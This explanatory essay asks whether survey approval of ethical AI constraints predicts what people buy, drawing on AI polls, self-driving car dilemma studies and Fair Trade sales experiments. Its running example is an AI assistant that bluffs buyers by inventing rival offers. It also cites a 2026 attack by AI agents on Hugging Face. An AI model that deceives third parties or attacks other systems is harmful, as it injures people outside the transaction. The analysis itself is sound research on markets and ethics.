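# Does Public Approval of Ethical AI Predict What People Will Buy?

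## Approval, intention and purchase: what is being predicted

Companies that build AI assistants decide what those assistants will refuse to do. Some refusals protect people other than the customer. For example, an assistant may decline to help its user cheat in an exam or lie to a business partner, even if the user would benefit. Limits on AI have wide support in surveys. In other markets, though, researchers have often found that more people praise an ethical product than buy it, a pattern they call the attitude–behaviour gap. If the same gap exists for AI, a company could build the assistant that the public says it wants and lose customers to a competitor whose assistant has fewer limits.

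Researchers disagree about whether the market will favour ethical AI. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that ethical AI should sell, because people trust a product more when they see it as ethical and are more willing to use a product they trust. The studies they cite mostly measured trust or intentions rather than use. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarise an opposing view, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks put forward in 2023. He argued that an AI without fixed ethical constraints can behave responsibly whenever that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained AI rules out, so competition may gradually select against the constraints.

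### One customer, four measures

Dana, a hypothetical customer, sells restored furniture online and uses an AI assistant to answer buyers' messages. In a survey, she reads about an assistant that will not deceive third parties. For example, it will not tell a buyer that someone else has made an offer on a table when nobody has. Dana says this is the right way to build an assistant, that she is "somewhat likely" to get one, and that the feature is worth $2 a month to her. A few weeks later, she subscribes to a competing assistant that bluffs whenever she tells it to.

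Dana's remark about the right way to build an assistant is *stated approval*, a judgement given in a survey, without paying anything, that a product or rule is right or good. Her answer "somewhat likely" is a *purchase intention*, a person's report of how likely they are to buy or use a product. The $2 is her *willingness to pay*, the most she would pay for a product or one of its features. Her subscription to the rival is *revealed demand*, what people buy, use or keep at real prices and with real alternatives.

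Dana need not have lied at any point. She will choose the honest assistant only if

$$w \ge (p_h - p_r) + g$$

where $w$ is what the assistant's honesty is worth to her, $p_h$ and $p_r$ are the monthly prices of the honest assistant and the rival, and $g$ is whatever else she gives up by choosing the honest one. Suppose the honest assistant costs $22, the rival costs $20, and bluffing brings in an extra $5 a month. Honesty would then have to be worth $7 to her, and she said $2. Perhaps she had already allowed for the lost $5 when she answered, in which case a $2 premium is just bearable and a $3 premium still loses her. Most survey questions leave it unclear which of these a respondent had in mind.

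Approval can also fail to lead to a purchase for more ordinary reasons. Some people who approve of honest assistants have no use for one, and some who mean to subscribe never get round to it. Others would pay enough but may not know which product has the feature.

Privacy is a real example of this attrition. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversation data. Roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. The 18% is self-reported, so it only approximates revealed demand. It also understates how many people act on their concern, since users can delete their history or switch to a temporary chat for free.

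Zou also estimated willingness to pay by asking each respondent to make six choices between two hypothetical plans, or neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in three features. Keeping human reviewers out of the conversations raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar lowered it by about one point. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of price gives the feature's value in dollars. In the full model, that was $11.20 a month for keeping human reviewers out, $6.46 for answers free of sponsored content, and $2.97 for a promise not to train on conversations.

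Nobody in that experiment paid anything, and people tend to state higher valuations when no real money is involved, which economists call hypothetical bias. A survey can instead attach real consequences to the answer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked with four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. Anyone who bid at least the researchers' cost price got access at that price, and anyone who bid less got no access. Because the bid did not affect the price, participants who bid too high risked paying more than the subscription was worth to them, and those who bid too low risked missing one they would have been happy to buy. Economists call this an incentive-compatible measure because people do best by answering truthfully.

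Purchase-intention questions can also ask whether people would pay. PSE Consulting asked 4,250 adults in Britain, the United States, France and Germany, all of whom used AI while shopping online, to choose between two shopping assistants. According to TechRound, 43% said they would use a free assistant whose recommendations were influenced by advertising, and 27% said they would pay for an impartial one. This is more informative than asking whether impartial advice is a good thing, but the 27% had not subscribed or paid.

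### What a constraint gives up, and for whom

An *ethical constraint* is a limit on what an AI product does, kept for moral reasons even when the user would gain from crossing it. Ao and Wu model a very clear case, in which the "moral AI" can only cooperate. Their unconstrained AI may cooperate too, but its owner can tell it to defect. A *self-serving setting* is a design that puts the user's interests or wishes ahead of the interests of others.

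Actual products mix the two. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic each combine fixed rules that no user can switch off with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models change the filtering thresholds for hate speech or dangerous content but always blocks certain core harms. xAI's policy puts more weight on user control, within legal and safety limits. Buyers are therefore choosing among products with different degrees and kinds of constraint. This matters because the constraints differ in what people have to give up and in who has to give it up.

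| What the constraint does | Example | Who gives something up | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects others at the user's cost | The assistant refuses to help its user cheat | The user | The people the user deals with |
| Protects the user from the product | The company keeps chats private; the assistant does not manipulate | Mainly the supplier, and the user if the price rises | The user |
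| Protects the user from their own wishes | The assistant does not flatter | The user, who misses a pleasant answer | The same user, later on |
| Limits the supplier's conduct | The company will not sell its AI for mass surveillance | The supplier, which loses the sale | Often people who never use the product |

Dana's case is in the top row. Zou's $11.20 belongs in the row below, because people who pay to keep their conversations private are buying something for themselves. Evidence that people will pay for privacy is therefore a poor guide to whether they will pay for an assistant that refuses to bluff on their behalf.

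An experiment by Carroll and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate ethical concern from self-interest. They had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose repeatedly between two AI systems, each of which displayed four ethical principles from a list of 11. Privacy ranked first, while sustainability and solidarity, which mostly benefit other people, ranked last, which suggests a preference for protecting oneself. Justice and fairness ranked second overall and first when the AI was assessing a bank loan. That could also reflect self-interest, because respondents were imagining themselves as the loan applicant, who would benefit from a fair algorithm. About 47% of participants fell into a group that the researchers labelled "ethically disengaged", with no particular preference except for responsibility. Because the systems had no prices, the results rank the principles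 but don't show how much people would pay for them.

When people describe the AI they want in their own words, they disagree about constraints more than a yes-or-no poll would suggest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 such descriptions from 75 countries in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Some respondents asked for guardrails and others rejected them, occasionally as censorship. Even the 49% is hard to place in the table, because a user can want true answers from an assistant without minding if it misleads someone else.

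### Externalities, free-riding and social dilemmas

If Dana's assistant invents a rival offer, the buyer pays more for the table, and neither Dana nor the company that made the assistant bears that loss. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a purchase, in this case Dana's subscription. Externalities also arise between firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives the example of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper argues that when one firm's agents can harm other firms, private investors in AI may not count all the costs, so a government might improve matters by holding investment below the market level.

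Honesty also has external benefits. Where most sellers tell the truth, buyers believe what they read and deals close quickly. Dana benefits from that trust whether or not her own assistant is honest. Taking a benefit while leaving others to provide it is called *free-riding*.

Now suppose that Dana often bargains with another trader who also uses an assistant. Ao and Wu analyse such encounters as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Each side gets a payoff $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$, with $T > R > P > S$. Let defecting mean bluffing, and let $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. Bluffing is better for Dana whatever the other trader does, since it gets her 4 instead of 3 if the other trader is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other trader bluffs. The same is true for the other trader,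 so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it.

A purely selfish Dana therefore has good reason to support a rule that makes every assistant honest, because it would take her from 1 to 3. She has equally good reason to buy the bluffing assistant while no such rule exists. Surveys on self-driving cars are the best-known case of people praising one design for everyone and preferring another for themselves. Calling such people hypocrites seems too quick, because whether to support a rule for everyone and which subscription to buy for oneself are different questions, and a consistent person can answer them differently.

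An externality creates a social dilemma only when the harm comes back to the people making the choice. If bluffing assistants harmed only people who never used one, users as a group would lose nothing and would have no self-interested reason to want the rule. The payoffs also assume that the other side cannot tell which assistant Dana uses. If it can, a visible constraint works as a promise and may win her better treatment from people willing to cooperate. Ao and Wu build their model on that possibility.

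Free-riding is especially tempting in the bottom row of the table, because one subscriber's $20 a month will hardly change which contracts a large AI company accepts. If a boycott did succeed, people who had kept their subscriptions would benefit too.

### What the polls ask

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press article, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), reports that the other options were "about right", chosen by 27%, and "too slow", chosen by 8%. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Both results measure stated approval of a public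 policy, and neither question required respondents to consider a product or its price.

Another pollster found a similar first result in an earlier survey with different wording. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing", and offered "not sure" as an answer; 63% chose "too quickly".

In June and July the Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 adults whether government had done "(too little), (too much), or about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence". The Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said "too little". Among heavy users, meaning those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, the figure was 63%. Most heavy users therefore approve of stricter rules while using the products as they are, as one would expect of people in Dana's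 position. The regulation question again measures stated approval. The question about use comes closer to revealed demand, but it did not cover which assistant people used or what limits it had.

Some poll questions include a trade-off. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred speed. This is firmer evidence than answers to a question that mentions no downside. But slower development would affect everyone, whereas Dana alone would lose her $5 a month.

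Pollsters began asking about the supplier's conduct in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), run for an advocacy group in March, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether the US military should "implement safeguards to prevent the use of artificial intelligence" for those two purposes, and two thirds said definitely or probably yes. Asked what the US government should do about a company that refuses such uses, 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% said it should force the company to comply, 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the country, and 31% were not sure. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and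 31% with the Defense Secretary, with Democrats and Republicans far apart. These polls also measure stated approval, which a person can give Anthropic without ever having used Claude.

The level of approval depends on the wording. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even against the government's wishes. Support for the companies was 53% on a second question, which set their freedom to restrict military use against full access for the military. The two questions also differ in other ways, so this trade-off may not explain the whole drop. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tested eight wordings of a question about federal oversight and found support between 59% and 78%. Every wording got majority support, but a forecast based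 on the 78% figure would be quite different from one based on 59%.

Hardly any of these questions concern the top row of the table. The answers show that Americans want AI under control and would accept slower progress to get it, but not how many people approve of an assistant that refuses their own requests.

### The argument from approval to adoption

The case for expecting self-serving AI to win customers can be set out in five premises.

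1. Approval is high. Most people say that AI should accept ethical limits, including limits that cost the user something.
2. For ethical goods in general, stated approval overstates revealed demand.
3. Ethical constraints on AI are like those goods in the respects that matter.
4. Markets follow individual demand. The products that people choose for themselves gain users, and suppliers build more of them.
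5. Nothing intervenes: no law, default setting, large institutional buyer or agreement among companies changes what is on offer or what people choose.

Therefore, adoption will favour AI with self-serving settings.

"Favour" here means that such products gain share at the expense of constrained ones, not that constrained AI disappears. The first three premises don't establish even this weaker claim by themselves, because they show only that demand for constrained AI is smaller than the polls suggest, and it could still be large. If 80% of users approve of a constraint and only a quarter of those act on it, that is still 20% of the market. In Zou's survey, only ChatGPT, the main assistant of 58% of users, and Gemini, with 25%, had a larger share.

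## Self-driving cars that people praise but would not buy

Before AI assistants were in wide use, psychologists were already asking people whether they would buy a self-driving car whose ethics they admired. A car that will sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians is like an assistant that refuses to help its user cheat, because both protect other people in ways that leave the user worse off. With the car, the user could die, so it is an extreme test of whether approval leads to a purchase.

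*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and earned 25 cents each. Most of the questions involved a version of the same scenario, in which a self-driving car cannot brake in time to avoid a group of pedestrians. It must either kill them or swerve and kill its own passenger. A *protective* car saves its passenger regardless of the harm to others. A *casualty-minimising* car does whatever kills fewer people, a rule that ethicists call utilitarian.

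### What the six surveys found

In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were a little less confident that real cars would be programmed to minimise casualties.

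Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, 451 people judged dilemmas with between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose to about the level of the first survey as the number of pedestrians increased. People therefore approved of the sacrifice because it saved more lives, not because they thought a pedestrian's life should come before a passenger's.

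In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, alone or with somebody else. Even those who imagined a family member beside them rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, with an average between 54 and 66 out of 100. But when they rated how likely they would be to buy each car, the median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the casualty-minimising one, which in this scenario would kill them and their relative.

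In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They did this once for how moral each algorithm was, once for how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three questions. So participants had no general objection to killing one person to save ten, but they were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them to do it.

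These surveys compare stated approval with purchase intention, so the gap is between two answers to a questionnaire. Participants bought nothing and saw no prices, and few if any of them could have bought such a car in 2015.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers one compares. In the third survey, the 31-point difference between the two cars is a better measure of how much the ethical setting reduced interest in buying than the roughly 40 points between the moral rating and the 19. A person can think a car entirely moral and still not want any self-driving car, and even the protective car scored only 50. However, the 31-point difference comes from an especially painful version of the story. The drop from 50 points to 33 in the fourth survey is smaller, and easier to interpret because participants had the same budget each time.

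The lack of real stakes could have biased the results in either direction. People may overstate their willingness to sacrifice themselves, in which case the true gap between approval and willingness to buy is wider. Or a vivid description of their own death may have put them off a car they would have bought if no one had mentioned that risk.

### Opposition to a mandate

The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a rule that binds everyone. The fifth survey asked 376 people about a law requiring either human drivers or algorithms to make the sacrifice. They rated the sacrifice as moral in both cases, with a median of 70. They supported the law more for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version. Support was highest, between 33 and 46, for algorithms that saved ten lives.

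The sixth survey also asked 393 people how likely they would be to consider buying a self-driving car. The median answer was 59 if the government did not regulate the car's algorithm in this way, and 21 if it did.

Self-interest easily explains why people are reluctant to buy these cars, but not why they oppose the mandate. Suppose a person is in a crash of this kind, and let $q$ be the probability that they are the passenger rather than one of the ten pedestrians. They die with probability $q$ if every car minimises casualties, and with probability $1-q$ if every car protects its passenger. A purely selfish person should therefore want the mandate whenever $q$ is less than one half. For someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people involved, $q$ is $1/11$.

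Some participants may drive everywhere and hardly ever walk along a busy road, which would make their own $q$ much higher. Others may have answered as passengers because the scenario put them in the passenger seat, or may dislike a government deciding who dies. The surveys do not separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the result is a reason for caution about polls on AI regulation, because people who accept a drawback that everyone shares, such as the slower development in Gallup's question, may still reject a rule that might kill them in particular.

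The fall from 59 to 21 also combines several effects. MIT News' *Driverless cars*, a 2016 report on the study, pointed out that an unregulated car could follow any algorithm. Some participants may therefore have pictured one that protects its passengers, and others no particular algorithm. The lower figure may also reflect dislike of government control as well as dislike of the algorithm.

### Could a mandate cost lives?

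Self-driving cars might prevent most road deaths simply by driving better than people do. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore inferred from the sixth survey that if a mandate for the better algorithm put buyers off, the deaths caused by slower adoption could outnumber the lives the algorithm saved.

A simple model shows what this inference needs. Suppose that a complete switch to protective self-driving cars would prevent $s$ deaths a year, and that casualty-minimising cars would prevent a further $m$. Let $a_0$ be the share of traffic that switches without a mandate and $a_1$ the share that switches with one. If the benefit grows in proportion to that share, the mandate saves lives only when

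$$a_1(s+m) > a_0 s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{a_1}{a_0} > \frac{s}{s+m}.$$

The paper cites an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If $s$ is therefore 90 out of every 100 deaths, and the casualty-minimising algorithm prevents one more, the threshold is 90/91, and a mandate that reduces adoption by more than about 1.1% would increase deaths. Even if the algorithm prevented all ten remaining deaths, a 10% fall in adoption would cancel out the benefit. If 21 and 59 were real adoption rates, the ratio would be about 0.36, which is too low for any algorithm to offset.

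The arithmetic supports Bonnefon and colleagues, because fatal dilemmas are much rarer than ordinary crashes. But it is doubtful whether the 38-point fall in a hypothetical rating would reduce sales, and for how long. They wrote that the fall reflected opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and might not persist. A mandate that delayed adoption for a few months would do much less harm than one that kept buyers away for good, although in the example with one extra life saved, even a year's complete delay would take 90 years to make up.

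In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* (2020), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan extended the problem beyond cars. People make an *ethical opt-out* when they decline to use a machine because they reject the ethics it follows. A machine with better ethics does no good if people refuse to use it. For example, people who object to how an algorithm allocates kidneys can decline to register as donors, and American voters can elect judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

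Opting out of self-driving cars differs from switching to a less scrupulous competitor. If casualty-minimising and passenger-protecting cars are both on sale, a buyer who dislikes the first kind can buy the second. If the law allows only casualty-minimising cars, that buyer can keep driving an ordinary car, which may be more dangerous to everybody. The harm from opting out depends on what the buyer uses instead. It also depends on whether buyers know what the algorithm does, and Bonnefon and colleagues observe that people are mostly happy to use AI so long as they are not fully aware of it.

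### How well the gap replicates

The largest replication suggests that Rahwan greatly overstated the case when he told MIT News that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs." *Causes of Social Dilemma* (Morita and Managi, 2019) repeated the third survey in Japan, with 14,829 usable responses. The average moral rating was 59.4 out of 100, again on the side of sacrificing the passenger. But the average likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the casualty-minimising car and 41.9 for the protective one, a difference of only 3.1 points. The American gap, between 19 and 50, was much larger, although the two gaps are not directly comparable because the American figures are medians for a particular scenario.

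The Japanese averages don't show that respondents were fairly evenly split. About 37% were more likely to buy the protective car, 32% were more likely to buy the casualty-minimising one, and the rest rated them equally, often at zero. The approval gap is clearer in individual answers. Of those who thought sacrificing the passenger more moral and who also preferred one car to the other, 3,952 (about 61%) preferred the casualty-minimising car, in line with their moral judgement, and 2,489 preferred the protective one. A company selling only protective cars would therefore ignore many potential customers.

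Morita and Managi also found that respondents who were more confident that self-driving cars would reduce accidents gave slightly higher moral ratings to sacrificing the passenger, yet leaned slightly further towards buying the car that protects its passenger. A good safety record may therefore not close the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. One explanation they offer is that people who trust the technology expect a casualty-minimising car to work as designed, even if that means killing them. The effect was modest and the data are correlational, so they don't justify predicting that the gap will grow as the cars improve.

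Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, found the same gap in a quasi-representative sample of 1,006 Americans, which partly addresses the complaint about Mechanical Turk. Participants could choose to protect passengers, protect pedestrians or give neither priority. They chose to protect passengers significantly more often for a car they would buy or rent than for self-driving cars in general. None of three attempts to nudge them towards protecting pedestrians made a difference.

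In Gill's data, the gap did not appear among the 24% of participants who were most interested in buying a self-driving car. They were more inclined than the others to protect passengers, in other people's cars as well as their own. If these people buy first, early sales will favour cars that protect passengers, in line with the buyers' principles. The average opinion of the whole public can therefore be a poor predictor of sales in a market that begins with enthusiasts.

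### The passenger's view and the pedestrian's

Most of these surveys ask respondents to imagine being in the car, which affects their answers. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned people to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In their first experiment, with 325 participants, those answering as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as passengers were the least. In all three groups, willingness increased with the number of pedestrians. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which pools more than ten thousand decisions from seven studies, also reports that people tend to save the side they were led to imagine themselves on.

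These experiments asked what the car should do, not what people would buy, so they show that even stated approval shifts with self-interest. The original surveys may have understated approval by using the passenger's view. Mayer and colleagues also tested whether people support self-sacrifice merely to look good. They used an indirect questioning technique meant to make honest answers easier and found no sign that wanting to look good explained the results, so the praise seems sincere.

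Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that the passenger's view produces the gap. They reasoned that every car buyer is also a pedestrian at times, but the 2016 paper's scenarios obscured this. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the passenger, and others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians.

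In the first experiment, participants divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and one that would stay on course. Those who read about themselves only as the passenger put about £30,000 into the car that protected them, while those who read that they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian put about £40,000 into the car that saved the pedestrians. The second experiment produced nearly the same reversal. In the third, participants rated how willing they would be to buy and to ride in each car, and the preference again switched from the protective car to the one that minimised casualties.

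Such a large effect from a few extra words shows that the gap is not a fixed fact about human selfishness, but it is unclear whether the effect would hold when people actually buy cars. The algorithm in a buyer's own car matters to them mainly as a passenger, while their safety as a pedestrian depends on the algorithms in other people's cars. The two-sided scenario blurs this distinction because people must choose a car that might be carrying them or might be about to hit them. That is close to choosing a rule for everyone's car, so it isn't surprising that people give the same answer as when they are asked about everyone's car.

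Martin and colleagues told participants that they could be the one passenger or one of ten pedestrians. They say this gave participants even odds of being passenger or pedestrian, which would leave self-interest neutral. But a participant might reasonably put the chance of being the passenger at one in eleven, and a selfish participant would then also choose the car that minimises casualties. The experiments therefore show that people will prefer such a car when they think about both roles, but not that they will pay for one when its benefits go to strangers.

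### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

Many engineers and philosophers think this whole line of research is a distraction, for reasons that Gill summarises. Crashes with exactly two fatal options are extremely rare, a car's sensors would struggle to recognise one, and the car might not be able to carry out the choice anyway. Real outcomes are also uncertain, whereas in the surveys, one group is certain to die.

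Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, who ran the original surveys, reply in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the dilemma simplifies a trade-off that cars make all the time. They give the example of a self-driving car travelling between a cyclist and a truck. Moving away from the cyclist makes the cyclist safer but puts the passenger at more risk from the truck. No single manoeuvre decides who lives, but thousands of cars repeating it over millions of miles will affect how many cyclists and how many passengers die.

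Bonnefon and colleagues imagine two car models, one whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger and one whose crashes kill seven, and ask whether consumers would rush to buy the second. These ratios alone do not show which car is safer. Suppose that over the same distance the first model kills two passengers and four pedestrians, while the second kills one passenger and seven pedestrians. The second model halves the risk to the people inside, but total deaths rise from six to eight.

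This reply shows that the ethical question is real, but it is a weaker defence of the surveys' predictions about demand. A buyer would pay far more to avoid certain death than to reduce a risk slightly. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, they would pay $10 to avoid a one in a million chance. If the protective setting reduced a passenger's risk by only that much, a slightly lower price or a better seat could easily matter more to the buyer. In the earlier condition for a purchase, $g$ is what the buyer gives up by choosing the ethical product. The surveys made $g$ as large as possible, but it could be very small in ordinary driving.

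Gill argues that people react to how dreadful such an outcome is and tend to neglect how unlikely it is, as they do with plane crashes. To see whether this applied to cars, Gill asked the 1,006 Americans to divide 100 points among ten technical, legal and ethical problems, according to how important it was to solve each one before they would adopt a self-driving car. The choice between passenger and pedestrian received the most points, an average of 13.8, followed by bad weather with 12.1.

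That suggests people give the dilemma more weight than its frequency justifies. But the lead is narrow, since an even split would have given each problem ten points. Unlike most people visiting a car dealer, the participants had also just read about the dilemma and answered comprehension questions on it.

In a survey of 369 Americans, Bonnefon and colleagues asked some participants about their attitudes to self-driving cars before showing them three crash dilemmas, and asked others afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no discernible difference to excitement, fear, perceived safety or willingness to buy. This makes it less likely that the low purchase ratings were just a reaction to a gruesome story. But the questions were about self-driving cars in general, and people might still refuse to buy one that they knew would sacrifice them.

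### What people drive and ride in

Purchases of ordinary cars provide evidence from real buying decisions. Buying a heavy vehicle resembles choosing a protective setting, because heavy vehicles tend to protect the people inside and endanger the people they hit. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), Michelle White estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people. In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer held the weight of a person's own vehicle constant and found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the probability of a death by 47%.

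Drivers have bought heavy vehicles in large numbers despite the harm to others. These purchases reveal demand for a product that is much more dangerous to strangers than a lane-positioning algorithm is likely to be. But they are only loosely connected to the attitude–behaviour gap, because neither study measured whether buyers approved of heavy vehicles. People buy them for space, towing or looks as well as for protection, and some may not know about the risk to others. The evidence shows that a product can sell very well despite a serious externality, but not how many buyers acted against their own moral views.

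The manufacturer of a self-driving car is more likely than the buyer to choose its algorithm, and manufacturers have their own reasons to favour passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a study in which industry experts preferred saving passengers more strongly than the general population did. They also note that companies avoid the subject because any position could alienate either customers or the public. Gill mentions one carmaker that said its cars would always put passengers first and then quickly denied it. Public approval evidently had some influence on what that company was willing to say, but it may not have affected the cars it built.

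Paying passengers now ride in self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, in several countries. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had used a robotaxi within the previous six months. The interviewees had tried one mainly because of the low price, a recommendation from someone they knew, or curiosity. They liked the consistent driving, the clear routes and prices, and the feeling of a semi-private space without a driver.

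Interviewees worried about who would be accountable for an accident, and some were uncomfortable giving a machine control over life and death. Yet all of them had taken at least one ride, and one had taken more than a hundred. Their ethical concerns had not kept them out of the car, which is some evidence against the idea that everyone with such concerns refuses to ride.

This evidence is weak, though. All 18 riders were aged between 19 and 29, and the study recruited only people who had ridden in a robotaxi, so it would miss anyone who had refused on ethical grounds. The riders were also choosing between a robotaxi and other ways of travelling, not between a robotaxi that protects its passengers and one that minimises casualties, so their rides don't show which algorithm they would have picked. Deng and He cite a survey by Jia and colleagues that asked about this directly and found the familiar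 preference for robotaxis that give priority to their passengers.

Another study they cite, by Wei and colleagues, suggests why such answers may not predict ridership very well. It found that people's intentions to use robotaxis depended on expected performance, enjoyment and value for money, while their actual use depended on how easy the service was to use and on other people's influence.

Some of the riders Deng and He interviewed also complained that the cars drove too cautiously, while others trusted them for that reason. Caution protects passengers as well as pedestrians, so this is not a pure case of ethics against self-interest. But riders notice the trade-off on every trip, because caution makes the trip longer. A company could please impatient customers by making its cars a little more assertive around cyclists and pedestrians, without any customer having to choose an algorithm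 that kills somebody.

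## How much ethical approval turns into purchases of other goods

No dealer sells both passenger-protecting and casualty-minimising cars, so nobody can check the car surveys against sales. But shoppers have faced a milder choice of the same kind for decades, whether to pay a little more for coffee or towels whose producers work in decent conditions. Several research teams have persuaded shops to vary labels and prices, and then counted what customers bought. Their results are the best available test of the second premise of the argument from approval to adoption, that people buy fewer ethical goods than their stated approval suggests.

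In surveys, support for ethically made goods is very high. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, cite two American polls from 1999. In one, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In the other, roughly 80% said they would pay more for an item made under good working conditions.

Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to questions like these, and they can say yes to every good cause in turn. A stricter survey makes people choose between products that differ in price and several other features at once, so that choosing the ethical one means giving something up. Compared with such choices, simple questions about intention to buy considerably overstate people's intentions. The answers also vary so much for unrelated reasons that a company could hardly plan production around them.

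Pat Auger, Timothy Devinney and their colleagues used forced choices to find out which causes consumers care about most. *Fast fashion or clean clothes?*, by Ravi and Teitelbaum, summarises their studies. Child labour came first and safe working conditions second, while workers' right to join a union made no difference to purchasing decisions among non-Western consumers. Separate poll questions about each cause might have found majority support for all of them.

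Still, a forced choice in a survey is hypothetical if nobody has to pay.

### Coffee with a Fair Trade label

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports two experiments from 2008 and 2009 in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in developing countries a minimum price and prohibits forced and child labour. The stores sold coffee beans from self-service bins. Their two best-selling Fair Trade coffees were a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99.

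In the first experiment, half the stores put a small Fair Trade label on both bins for four weeks. The other half used a placebo label of the same size and colour that only highlighted the supplier's brand name. The groups then swapped labels. The placebo was important because a new label may attract customers whatever its message.

Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the placebo. The increase was about 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast, although the French roast figure is less certain. Prices stayed the same, so this was the label's effect when shoppers paid nothing extra.

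This is real demand from people spending their own money, but it is modest. The two coffees normally made up just under 18% of the chain's bulk coffee sales, so a 10% increase in their sales is less than 2% of the total. The figure probably understates how many customers cared, because some who did were already buying these coffees, and others may have preferred a different roast or missed the two-inch label.

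In the second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout, and each store charged an extra dollar a pound for four weeks. During those weeks the label read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!", so that customers would connect the higher price with the farmers rather than with better beans. Sales of the French roast held steady after an 8% price rise, but sales of the blend fell about 30% after a 9% rise. Some of the blend's buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

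Economists measure such responses by the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Using past promotions, Hainmueller and colleagues estimated elasticities of around −4 for the chain's coffees without a label linking the price to Fair Trade, which means an 8% price rise would cut sales by about a third. The blend's elasticity in the experiment was −3.3, so its customers reacted to price almost as strongly as they would have without the label.

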